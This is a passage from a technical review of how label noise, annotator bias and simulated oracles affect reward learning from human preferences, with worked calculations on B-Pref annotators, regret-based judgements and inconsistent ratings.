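| Majority of three | 100 | 84 and 16 | 37 bits |
| Three labels, all kept | 100 | – | 45 bits |

More pairs are usually better for training than more labels per pair, because a reward model can average out independent errors across similar pairs. If a study collects three labels per pair, it should keep the individual votes, because a unanimous answer is right 96% of the time and a two-to-one majority only 75%, the same as a single label.

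Repeated labels make more sense when new pairs are scarce or expensive, as when a physical robot has to perform each one. They are also useful for test data. If test labels are 75% accurate, reward models that are right 90% and 80% of the time score 70% and 65%, which halves the difference between them. Repeating labels helps little on near-ties. If each annotator is right 55% of the time, a majority of three is right 57.5% of the time.

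Extra effort can also go into finding better pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies comparisons that include the best of N candidates. It recommends a larger N when human labels are scarce, and more comparisons with a smaller N when labels are cheap. It says that finding the best candidate takes at most log₂ N comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, which for eight candidates is seven rather than three. Increasing N is therefore less attractive when people make every comparison.

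Repeated labels help less when annotators share errors. Suppose every annotator mislabels the same 20% of pairs, and each also errs independently on 6.25% of the rest. Each is still right 75% of the time, but a majority of three is now right only 79% of the time, and no number of votes can raise that above 80%. If all the errors are shared, the second and third labels add nothing. Labelling more pairs doesn't remove shared errors either, but it does train the reward model on more situations.

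The 32 votes per pair in Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic data all came from one model, so taking the majority could reduce the effect of that model's random variation but not its biases. On helpfulness, an average of 92% of the votes for a pair matched the majority, so a single vote would have given the same label about nine times in ten. With one vote per pair, the same money would have bought about 22 times as many pairs.

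## Random errors in labels and how to simulate them

The calculations for repeated labels mostly assumed that an annotator is equally likely to mislabel any pair. People make more errors on close pairs, where many errors can harm a reward model less than a few on easy pairs. A simulated annotator therefore needs both an error rate and a rule for which pairs it mislabels.

### B-Pref's simulated annotator

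The rules that Lee and colleagues wrote for B-Pref in 2021 are still in use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, adapts them from comparisons to positive and negative labels. For each pair of segments, the annotator goes through four steps:

1. If both returns are below a threshold, it skips the query, as a person might when neither clip shows the behaviour they want.
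2. If the returns differ by less than a second threshold, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it makes a random choice, preferring segment 1 with the Bradley–Terry probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂))).
4. With probability ε, it reports the opposite of its choice.

The rationality constant β sets how closely the choice follows the returns. At β = 0 the annotator picks either segment with equal probability, and as β grows it approaches a perfect oracle. A discount factor γ can also make the annotator short-sighted in step 3, by multiplying the reward k steps before the end of the segment by γ^k.

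Lee and colleagues used six settings. Oracle is perfect, and each of the others changes one thing about it:

| Setting | β | γ | ε | Skips | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Infinite | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| Mistake | Infinite | 1 | 0.1 | No | No |
| Skip | Infinite | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Equal | Infinite | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Myopic | Infinite | 0.9 | 0 | No | No |

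Both thresholds follow the rule described earlier for ties, 10% of the policy's average segment return. If the policy earns 400 points in a 1,000-step episode, an average 50-step segment earns 20, so the thresholds are 2. They rise as the agent improves. (In discussing their results, Lee and colleagues describe Skip as dropping pairs with similar behaviour, but their algorithm drops pairs in which both segments are poor.)

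Myopic imitates someone who mainly remembers the end of a clip. In a 50-step segment, the last step has a weight of 1 and the first a weight of 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006. Suppose one segment earns a point per step for 40 steps and then nothing, while another earns nothing for 40 steps and then a point per step for ten. Their returns are 40 and 10, but their weighted returns are 3.4 and 6.5, so Myopic labels the worse segment as better. More labels won't average out this kind of error. The robot-arm tasks use 25-step segments, in which the first step still has a weight of 0.08, so the same γ of 0.9 has a milder effect.

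### Close calls and slips

Stoc behaves like a person who can't quite tell which clip is better, and Mistake like one who sometimes presses the wrong button. The table gives the chance that each prefers the better segment:

| Annotator | Return gap of 3 | Return gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 100% |
| Stoc (β = 1) | 95.3% | 57.4% |
| Mistake (ε = 0.1) | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Both faults together | 86.2% | 56.0% |

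An annotator with both faults can end up favouring the better segment in two ways. Either it chooses correctly and doesn't flip, which has a probability of p(1 − ε), or it chooses wrongly and flips, which has a probability of (1 − p)ε. The total is

p′ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

For the gap of 3, this is 0.8 × 0.953 + 0.1 = 0.862. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) uses a more general formula in which ε can vary from pair to pair.

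A wrong label does more damage on an easy pair than on a close one. As the first section explained, a label's pull on the predicted gap equals the difference between the label and the predicted probability. If the reward model already predicts a gap of 3, a correct label widens it with a pull of 0.047, while a wrong label narrows it with a pull of 0.953, which is 20 times as strong. At a gap of 0.3, the wrong label's pull is only 1.3 times as strong. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, point out that this ratio grows as the gap widens. A wrong label on a close pair also does the policy little harm, because the two segments are almost equally good.

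Li and colleagues have some direct evidence that random errors affect training differently from a model's own labelling errors. They had a small vision-language model, which reads both text and images, label pairs of images from CartPole, a task in which the agent must keep a rod upright. The model got 45.8% of the labels wrong, close to guessing, but most of its errors were on similar images. The agent trained on these labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random. For a larger model that got only 7% wrong, random flips gave the better return (−22 against −158), though Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once.

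### Why random flips keep the order

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Flips therefore move every preference towards 50% by the same proportion, but never past it if ε is below one half. With enough labels for a pair, the majority will still favour the better segment. The label swaps in Early and colleagues' experiment pulled expected returns towards the average, but kept their order for a similar reason.

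The number of labels needed rises quickly with the fraction of labels flipped, ε. Detecting a slight preference takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without flips. That is 1.6 times as many when ε is 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. In a study with a few hundred labels, most kinds of behaviour appear in only a handful of pairs, so the errors have little chance to cancel out. A flexible neural network may also learn the wrong labels as if they were right.

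Flips also cause an error that more labels alone won't fix. They shrink large gaps between scores more than small ones, so Bradley–Terry scores can put two segments in the wrong order if nobody compares them directly. Suppose segments A, B, C and D have returns of 0, 2, 4 and 6. An annotator with β = 1 and ε = 0.1 compares A with B, B with C, and A with D, thousands of times each. It prefers the better segment 80.5% of the time when the gap is 2, which fits a predicted gap of 1.42, and 89.8% of the time when the gap is 6, which fits a predicted gap of 2.18. The reward model will then place C 2.83 above A, but D only 2.18 above A. Adding as many comparisons of C with D restores the correct order. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes the underlying problem, which is that a teacher who makes slips produces labels that no reward function can explain.

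### The same β on different tasks

Because β multiplies the gap between returns, its effect depends on the units of the reward. Suppose gaps of 0.3, 1 and 3 are equally common in a dataset. At β = 1, the annotator gets 24.7% of the labels wrong. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would reduce this to 1.6% without changing the task or the annotator's β.

Lee and colleagues made their skip and tie thresholds depend on the policy's returns because reward scales differ between tasks, but they set β to 1 on every task. Their Stoc annotator may therefore be much less reliable on one task than on another, and a method may do worse with Stoc on one task only because it received more wrong labels there.

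The same issue arises with language models. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, calculated the percentage of labels that would be correct if the rewards of both responses came from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It depends only on β × σ, and is 67.5% when this product is 1 and 77.8% when it is 2. In the experiments described earlier, Bradley–Terry sampling made 5% to 15% of Zhou and Biyik's labels wrong and changed 33.6% of Aouad and colleagues' labels. A study should report the percentage of wrong labels as well as β. Better still, it can try several values of β on a sample of pairs and choose the one whose percentage best matches that of human labellers.

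### Why perfect labels do not fit the loss

The Bradley–Terry loss is based on a model in which the worse segment sometimes wins. If one segment wins nine out of ten comparisons with another, the loss is lowest at a predicted reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. If it wins all ten, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain the general condition, which Lester Ford Jr. proved in 1957. The best-fitting scores are finite only if the segments cannot be divided into two groups so that one group won every comparison against the other. A perfect oracle's labels always allow such a division, because the segment with the highest return never loses and can form a group by itself.

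A neural network that can order all the labelled pairs correctly has the same problem, so a perfect oracle's labels do not determine the scale of the learned rewards. Lee and colleagues limited the scale by keeping each predicted step reward between −1 and 1. Even so, a reward model can learn a large difference between two almost equal returns, because a perfect oracle gives the same label whether the better return is higher by a little or a lot.

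Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model for language only has to rank responses correctly, since the system will choose the response with the highest score. This is a fair argument for best-of-n sampling, but it is less convincing when actions have random outcomes, as in the earlier choice between a certain return and a gamble.

Sampling the labels with Bradley–Terry probabilities removes the mismatch but introduces wrong labels. It also gives methods that use the Bradley–Terry loss an advantage they won't have with human labels, because the simulated errors are exactly the kind the loss assumes.

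### How methods fared on B-Pref

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO (their updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method) on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, which never give a wrong answer. They often did badly with Stoc and Mistake, even though Mistake flipped only one label in ten.

On Quadruped, the harder of the walking tasks, the methods did better with Equal and Skip than with Oracle. Lee and colleagues don't explain this, but the mismatch with the loss may be part of the reason. A tie trains the reward model to keep two similar returns close together, whereas Oracle's forced choice pushes them apart. With Skip, the reward model isn't trained to rank one failure above another. Perfect comparisons therefore don't always give the best results, and an experimenter who wants an upper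 limit should also test an oracle with ties.

Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a standard remedy for wrong labels that replaces the targets 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. It helped only marginally on Walker with 500 queries and the Mistake annotator. This is unsurprising, because at a predicted gap of 3, smoothing reduces the gradient from a wrong label only from 0.95 to 0.90.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the prediction instead of the label. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which makes the predicted probability 0.9P + 0.05. The pull of a wrong label is then 0.44 at a gap of 3 and 0.04 at a gap of 6, so a label that contradicts strong evidence has little effect on the reward model.

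### Estimating the error rate from agreement

Researchers rarely know how often people are wrong, but they can measure how often two people agree. If each annotator errs independently at rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e).

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

Banerjee and colleagues cite the 63% agreement that Yuntao Bai and others reported in 2022 for their data on helpful responses, which implies an error rate of 24.5%. B-Pref's Mistake annotator has an error rate of 10%, which would produce 82% agreement, so it is considerably more reliable than Bai's labellers appear to be.

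Newer agreement figures vary with the task. Banerjee and colleagues measured agreement between two of the researchers on helpfulness and on summaries. *TaP* (2025) measured it for responses from two language models, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) for legal answers that people judged using a rubric. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each pair of research reports. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive.

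| What people compared | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful responses (Banerjee) | 80% | 11.3% |
| Responses from two language models | Nearly 80% | About 11% |
| Legal answers | About 80% | About 11% |
| Research reports | 71.4% | 17.3% |
| Summaries (Banerjee) | 60% | 27.6% |
| Persuasive arguments | 56% | 32.7% |

Disagreement is easily confused with error. Rajaram and colleagues cite a 25% disagreement rate among labellers as evidence for realistic error rates, but by this formula, 25% disagreement implies an error rate of 14.6%. In the study of research reports, the experts' 71.4% agreement is treated as a practical upper limit for any model trained on the labels. But if the experts' errors were independent, a model that was always right would match a single expert 82.7% of the time.

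The formula assumes that every pair has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that both annotators are right more than half the time. It also assumes that they have the same error rate on every pair and that their errors are independent. None of this is quite true of people, and the effect can be large:

- If annotators share errors, the formula gives too low a rate. In the earlier example of annotators who all mislabel the same 20% of pairs, each is wrong 25% of the time. They agree on 91% of pairs, which implies an error rate of only 5%.
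- If errors cluster on hard pairs, the formula also gives too low a rate. Annotators who are always right on half the pairs and guess on the rest are wrong 25% of the time, but their 75% agreement implies 14.6%.
- If annotators want different things, the formula counts their differences of taste as errors.

Banerjee and colleagues' figure for summaries is also uncertain because it comes from only 50 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The implied error rate could be anywhere from 16% to 50%, and 50% is the rate expected from random guessing.

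Asking the same person twice avoids differences of taste between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 cases. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. By the formula, these figures imply error rates of about 15% and 29%. People err more on close pairs, but they also reverse a fair number of clear preferences. A realistic simulated annotator therefore probably needs both a finite β and some flips. With only 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones, the rates are very uncertain, and some participants may have changed their minds.

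Researchers who have an oracle can also compare its labels with a person's. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) disagreed with their simulated labeller on 30% of labels when sorting an agent's paths into categories. Part of the disagreement arose because people accepted paths that ended just outside a target region and the simulated labeller did not, so it would be a mistake to simulate this as 30% random error.

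### Methods designed for wrong labels

Researchers test many noise-robust methods only on uniform label flips. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of language models, describes flipping the labels on a fixed share of pairs as a standard protocol.

RIME, a method from 2024, compares each label with the reward model's own prediction. It trusts labels that roughly match the prediction and reverses some of those that strongly contradict it. Li and colleagues tested it with uniform flips on three simulated robots, with five runs each:

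| Mean final return | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| HalfCheetah | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Quadruped | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |

Even RIME, a method built for uniform flips, loses a quarter of its return on Walker and over 40% on Quadruped when the share of flipped labels rises from 10% to 20%. It also has to rely on a reward model trained on the same faulty labels. When errors depended on the content of the segments, methods with no protection against errors often did as well or better.

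*TREND* (2025) trains three reward models that filter labels for one another, and reports high success rates on robot-arm tasks with up to 40% of labels wrong. It also uses a few expert demonstrations, which provide information about the task independently of the faulty labels. The result therefore doesn't show that filtering alone could work with so many errors.

Other methods do not learn from pairs. Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response was the preferred one, without looking at its rival. According to Rajaram and colleagues, this did better than the Bradley–Terry loss when more than 10% of labels were wrong. Rajaram and colleagues' method, SARA, puts all the preferred segments in one group and all the rejected ones in another. It learns what the preferred segments have in common, then rewards the agent for behaviour that resembles them. When the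 group is large, a few mislabelled segments have little effect on what SARA learns.

They compared SARA with three other methods on six offline datasets. The table averages the normalised returns over all six:

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 76.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| Preference Transformer with filtering | 75.4 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 64.4 |
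| DPPO | 69.5 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 51.7 |

SARA held up best, although not on every dataset. The labels came from existing datasets of human preferences, so they already contained some errors before the flipping. If people had got 15% wrong, flipping 20% would bring the error rate to 0.6 × 15% + 20% = 29%.

These returns make all the methods look more robust than they are. Training on the true reward gave an average of 76.2, less than SARA achieved with a fifth of the labels flipped. On one Walker dataset that includes expert behaviour, flipping 40% of the labels left the Preference Transformer with rewards that correlated negatively with the true ones (−0.14). The policy trained on those rewards still scored 93.7, compared with 107.6 for the true reward. An offline algorithm can do well on such data by imitating the behaviour in it, as Shin and colleagues found with constant rewards. The correlations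 are more informative. On the same dataset, SARA's fell from 0.84 with no labels flipped to 0.51 with 40% flipped.

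## Human errors that follow a pattern

Noise-robust methods are usually tested by flipping every label with the same probability, which simulates a person whose mistakes are unrelated to the content of the clip or text. Real mistakes often depend on that content, and collecting more labels then makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

### Two annotators who are wrong equally often

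Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The longer answer is better in 750 pairs and the shorter one in the other 250. One annotator always chooses the longer answer. Another judges by quality but presses the wrong button a quarter of the time. Each gets about 250 labels wrong.

| | Always picks the longer | Random slips |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels when the longer answer is better | 100% | 75% |
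| Correct labels when the shorter answer is better | 0% | 75% |
| Chance that a majority of nine labels is wrong when the shorter is better | 100% | 4.9% |
| Agreement between two such annotators | 100% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy of the best model on held-out labels of the same kind | 100% | 75% |

A reward model trained on the second annotator's labels can learn to rank every pair correctly, since that annotator picks the better answer three times out of four in both groups. Trained on the first annotator's labels, it learns to measure length, and a language model trained on that reward will pad its answers. The usual quality checks, agreement between annotators and accuracy on held-out labels, won't reveal the problem, because the biased labels get perfect scores on both and the useful labels get mediocre ones.

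Real annotators give quality some weight. Suppose they follow the Bradley–Terry model but add half a point to an answer's score for every extra 100 words. If the shorter answer is better by 1 point and the longer one has 300 more words, the annotators judge the longer answer better by 0.5 points and choose it 62% of the time. After 100 labels on such pairs, the 95% confidence interval for that 0.5-point gap runs from 0.1 to 0.9. After 10,000 labels, it narrows to between 0.46 and 0.54, but the estimate still favours the worse answer.

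### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

In control tasks, the oracle and the person may judge a segment by different criteria. Nearly all the oracles described so far add up the rewards in each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return. They think people pay more attention to how well the agent chose, which they measure by regret, the return the agent lost through poor choices during the segment.

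Write V*(s) for the value of a state s, meaning the highest return an agent could expect to collect from there onwards. If actions have certain results, then

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the segment + V*(end)).

A segment made up entirely of the best available actions has a regret of zero. The regret model of human choice is the Bradley–Terry formula with regret in place of return and the sign reversed, so the segment with less regret usually wins:

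P(prefers 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂)).

The two models can give opposite answers. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point for each coin it picks up, and earns 50 points on arrival. It starts five moves from its destination, with three coins in the other direction. Driving straight there earns 50 − 5 = 45 points, the highest possible total.

| Segment | Sum of rewards | Value of the end state | Regret |
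|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves towards the destination | −3 | 48 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |
| Three moves away, with a coin on each | 0 | 42 | 45 − (0 + 42) = 3 |

An annotator who follows partial return prefers the coins 95% of the time, while one who follows regret prefers the direct route equally often. In a more dramatic example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall and another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The clip of the first car stops before the impact, so its sum of rewards is higher.

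When outcomes depend partly on luck, regret compares the expected return of each action with that of the best action. Buying a winning lottery ticket therefore still counts as a mistake, even though its partial return is high. A third measure, the change in expected return, keeps the formula above even when luck is involved, so the agent gets credit for winning.

Regret labels can also show whether a gamble is worth taking, which can't be worked out from the order of the returns alone. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. An oracle that compares regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe option when it is 9. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret labels on every possible pair are always enough to identify the best policies.

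### Which model fits people better

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers learned a delivery game in which they drove a van around a 10-by-10 grid, with the rewards described as dollar amounts. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. The researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

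The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, against 0.69 for guessing. This means that regret typically gave a person's actual answer a 57% chance, and partial return gave it 54%. Regret is the better description, but neither predicts people well. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because workers could also answer "same", and no prediction scores below 0.69 on a tie. A second analysis is more persuasive, because it found that among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the segment that had done more for the van's prospects.

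The choice of model also affected the policies. With about 180 preferences or more, reward models that assumed either form of judgement always led to near-optimal driving. With fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. Knox and colleagues had also collected a second batch of pairs solely to help the partial-return model, and without that batch its policies did worse than random driving.

The problem was that comparisons of equal-length segments don't determine what constant is added to the reward for each move. In this game, changing the reward per move from −1 to +1 makes it best never to reach the goal. The second batch paired segments that ended early with segments that didn't, and those comparisons do depend on the constant.

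A reward model built on the wrong assumption that people judge segments by total reward can still learn something useful from their labels. Regret is the sum, over the steps of a segment, of how far each action fell short of the best one. The model can therefore fit regret labels by giving each step a score of minus its shortfall. When transitions are deterministic, these scores equal the true rewards plus potential-based shaping, with the optimal value function V* as the potential, so the best policy stays the same.

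A weakness of the regret model is that it assumes people can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues deliberately chose a game in which bad moves are obvious but the best move is often hard to find. Labellers' choices may follow regret less closely in tasks where they lack expertise.

### Getting people to judge as the method assumes

Researchers using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can also try to get people's preferences to fit the model more closely. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the same kind of delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They compared people steered towards partial return, people steered towards regret and a control group.

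| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each segment's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in one game, then collect labels in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

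Showing people each path's partial return or regret requires the true reward function, so it only proves that people can be influenced. Rewording the question takes no extra work. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The partial return group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that send the van to a random exit, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage judgements of the change in expected return. Answers did not shift significantly in that direction, but they did shift significantly towards regret. The question about decision-making, which the researchers had meant to shift answers towards regret, produced no significant shift.

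The third experiment further supports regret as a description of untrained people's preferences. In the second game, the control group followed regret more closely than the group trained on partial return followed partial return. This left little room for training to increase agreement with regret, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mainly attribute training's limited effect to fatigue from calculating regret, which is hard.

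Labels that fit the assumed model better usually led to better policies. The exception was people who had learned to calculate partial return, whose labels matched it closely but led to comparatively poor policies. The researchers attribute this to what partial-return labels leave undetermined, even when they are perfect.

The groups were small and carefully filtered. In the rewording experiment, the researchers discarded data from 33 of the 60 participants for poor comprehension or inattention. A project that kept everyone's labels would also have to deal with those participants' errors.

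### Labelling whole trajectories

If people judge by regret, a realistic oracle should label by regret too. But computing regret requires knowing the best achievable return from each state, and finding that is as hard as solving the task. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, faced this problem with simulated tasks such as giving insulin to a diabetic patient and setting lockdown rules in a pandemic. Their method uses preferences, which were simulated in this work, to correct a flawed reward function written by a person.

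The oracle compared whole trajectories by return. When two trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task, their starting values cancel and no reward remains to be earned at the end. The difference in return then equals the difference in regret, at least where actions have deterministic results. In the van example, if both drivers continue to the destination by the shortest route, their total returns are 45 and 42, and both models predict a preference for the direct route. Where outcomes depend on chance, the labels follow the change in expected return, so they favour good luck as well as good decisions.

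But each label then covers many more steps, which makes it harder for the reward model to learn which ones made the difference. A trajectory in the insulin task has 5,760 steps, compared with 50 in a typical segment. The researchers suspect that this difficulty caused some of the noise in their results. They also admit that nobody knows whether people use regret to judge complete trajectories. Although the oracle's two candidate rules now agree, a person judging something that long may not follow either of them.

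### Looks and memory

People also respond to things that no version of the return includes. For *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers compared animations of a robot arm opening a window, with each clip's return shown on the screen for reference. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

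The reward function for the window-opening task depends on the window handle's distance from its open position and the robot hand's distance from the handle. It has no term for smoothness, so the volunteers made a systematic error only if opening the window is all that matters. The displayed returns had more influence in the delivery game, where the volunteers had learned that the score was the goal.

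Memory produces another pattern of error. According to the peak-end rule, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others introduced, people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (2021) lists evidence for the rule from several areas, including pain during medical procedures and satisfaction with material goods. Bewley and Lecue apply the rule to trajectories that people watch as they unfold, not to static displays such as line plots.

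Suppose a person scores a clip by averaging the rewards at its peak and its last step:

| Clip of ten steps | Return | Peak | Last step | Remembered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points at every step | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing for eight steps, then 5 and 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

The person prefers the second clip, although its return is less than half that of the first. B-Pref's Myopic annotator reproduces the effect of the ending but not the effect of the peak. If a robot stumbled badly halfway through an otherwise good walk, the stumble would count little against it with Myopic but might count heavily with a person.

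The peak-end rule and regret can both explain why someone favours a clip that ends well. The peak-end rule depends on how good the last moments looked, while regret depends on where the agent ends up. A clip of a van that picks up a large bonus at the end of a wrong turn would distinguish them, because only a person who follows the peak-end rule would favour it.

It is uncertain how much the peak-end rule matters for clips of a second or two. *PREFAB* (2026), a study of how people label their own emotions, cites a finding that the rule strongly influences labels given afterwards. It also notes that research on the rule has typically dealt with single, separate experiences, whereas a recording may contain many overlapping events. Longer clips probably leave more room for memory effects, so asking people to judge whole trajectories calls for caution.

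Bewley and Lecue also mention the risk that people judge a clip by what they expect to happen next, or by something that almost happened. If a robot nearly falls, a viewer may mark it down for a fall that never took place.

### Answers without a stable preference

All these explanations assume that the person has a preference and reports it imperfectly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues challenge that assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). They draw on decades of survey research showing that people readily answer questions they have no opinion about. Psychologists call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, so a different wording produces a different answer.

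To look for such answers, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored on a 100-point scale. People scored chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

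The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by many people. In four pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a gap between a person's two scores could be correct. For the other three pairs, which Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 29% of the gaps were above 15 points and 17% were above 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

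In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved an identical prompt and response. One person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because the content gave people nothing to form an opinion on, and another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a person gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next. These classifications depend on how the researchers interpreted the content, and the 44 cases can't show how common inconsistency is, because they include only inconsistent ratings.

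In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators also tended to give lower harm scores. The more consistent half of the annotators gave scores that were 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm scores was −0.65. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

This result matters for simulation, because uniform flips would not shift the average verdict this way. But it doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room for a 15-point gap, so strict annotators will look consistent whether or not they have firm views. Filtering for consistency would then favour strict annotators. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering leads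 to better reward models.

They also address the objection that the annotators were simply careless, noting that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Another objection is that a richer statistical model, with separate settings for each annotator and item, could absorb the errors. They reply that different kinds of errors need different treatment. Researchers should discard or downweight answers with no preference behind them, while answers that depend on the wording may call for a better question.

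Ghafouri and colleagues concede that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another. They are mainly concerned with questions of value, such as harm or political neutrality. They also accept that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes easier than answering an abstract question. Both their datasets consist of scores, so the rates may be lower for comparisons. Some non-attitudes would also do little harm in a comparison. If two greetings are equally good, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a random choice between them.

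Constructed preferences are harder to simulate with a standard oracle. One way would be to give the oracle two reward functions and select between them based on the question's wording. If the reward model isn't given the wording, it will learn a blend of the two, weighted by how often each wording appears.

### Disagreement that isn't error

People with stable preferences can still give different answers because they want different things. Suppose 60 of 100 people always prefer brief answers and 40 always prefer thorough ones. Two of them chosen at random will agree about 52% of the time. The agreement formula from the previous section would convert that to an error rate of 40%.

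A reward model trained on the pooled labels, in which brief answers win 60% of the time, learns a reward gap of ln(60/40), or 0.41. An oracle with a single true reward and Bradley–Terry noise would produce the same 60% if brief answers were better by 0.41. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only if they record who gave each label. If everyone labels ten pairs, 60 of the 100 people choose the brief answer all ten times. With the noisy oracle, the chance of ten brief choices in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%.

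The two cases call for different behaviour from the trained system. Brief answers are best for everyone under the single true reward, but in the divided group they are wrong for 40 people and may be the worse choice overall. If a brief answer is worth 1 point to each person who likes brevity, and a thorough one is worth 5 to each of the others, brief answers provide 60 points in total and thorough ones 200, but simple choices don't record how much each person cares.

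Some apparent differences in values arise because annotators interpret the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Ghafouri and colleagues note that asking the same people again won't reveal this, because each applies their own interpretation consistently. Researchers can ask annotators how they understood the criterion, then define it more precisely. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to reflect what people value.

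No single ground-truth reward can represent a group of annotators with conflicting preferences. An oracle experiment can include this disagreement by giving simulated annotators different reward functions. The experimenter then has to report the return for each group of annotators separately, since an average would hide that a policy serves the majority and does badly for everyone else.

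## Testing oracle results against people in control tasks

A simulated annotator can copy the human errors that researchers already know about, but only an experiment with people can show whether results obtained with oracle labels hold for human labels. Such an experiment can measure how often people and the oracle give the same answer to a query, how well agents perform when trained on each set of labels, and whether competing methods rank in the same order with both.

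Ranking matters most in a test of methods, because the purpose of the test is to choose between them. Suppose methods A and B get these scores:

| | Oracle labels | Human labels, equal losses | Human labels, unequal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Method B | 80 | 60 | 78 |

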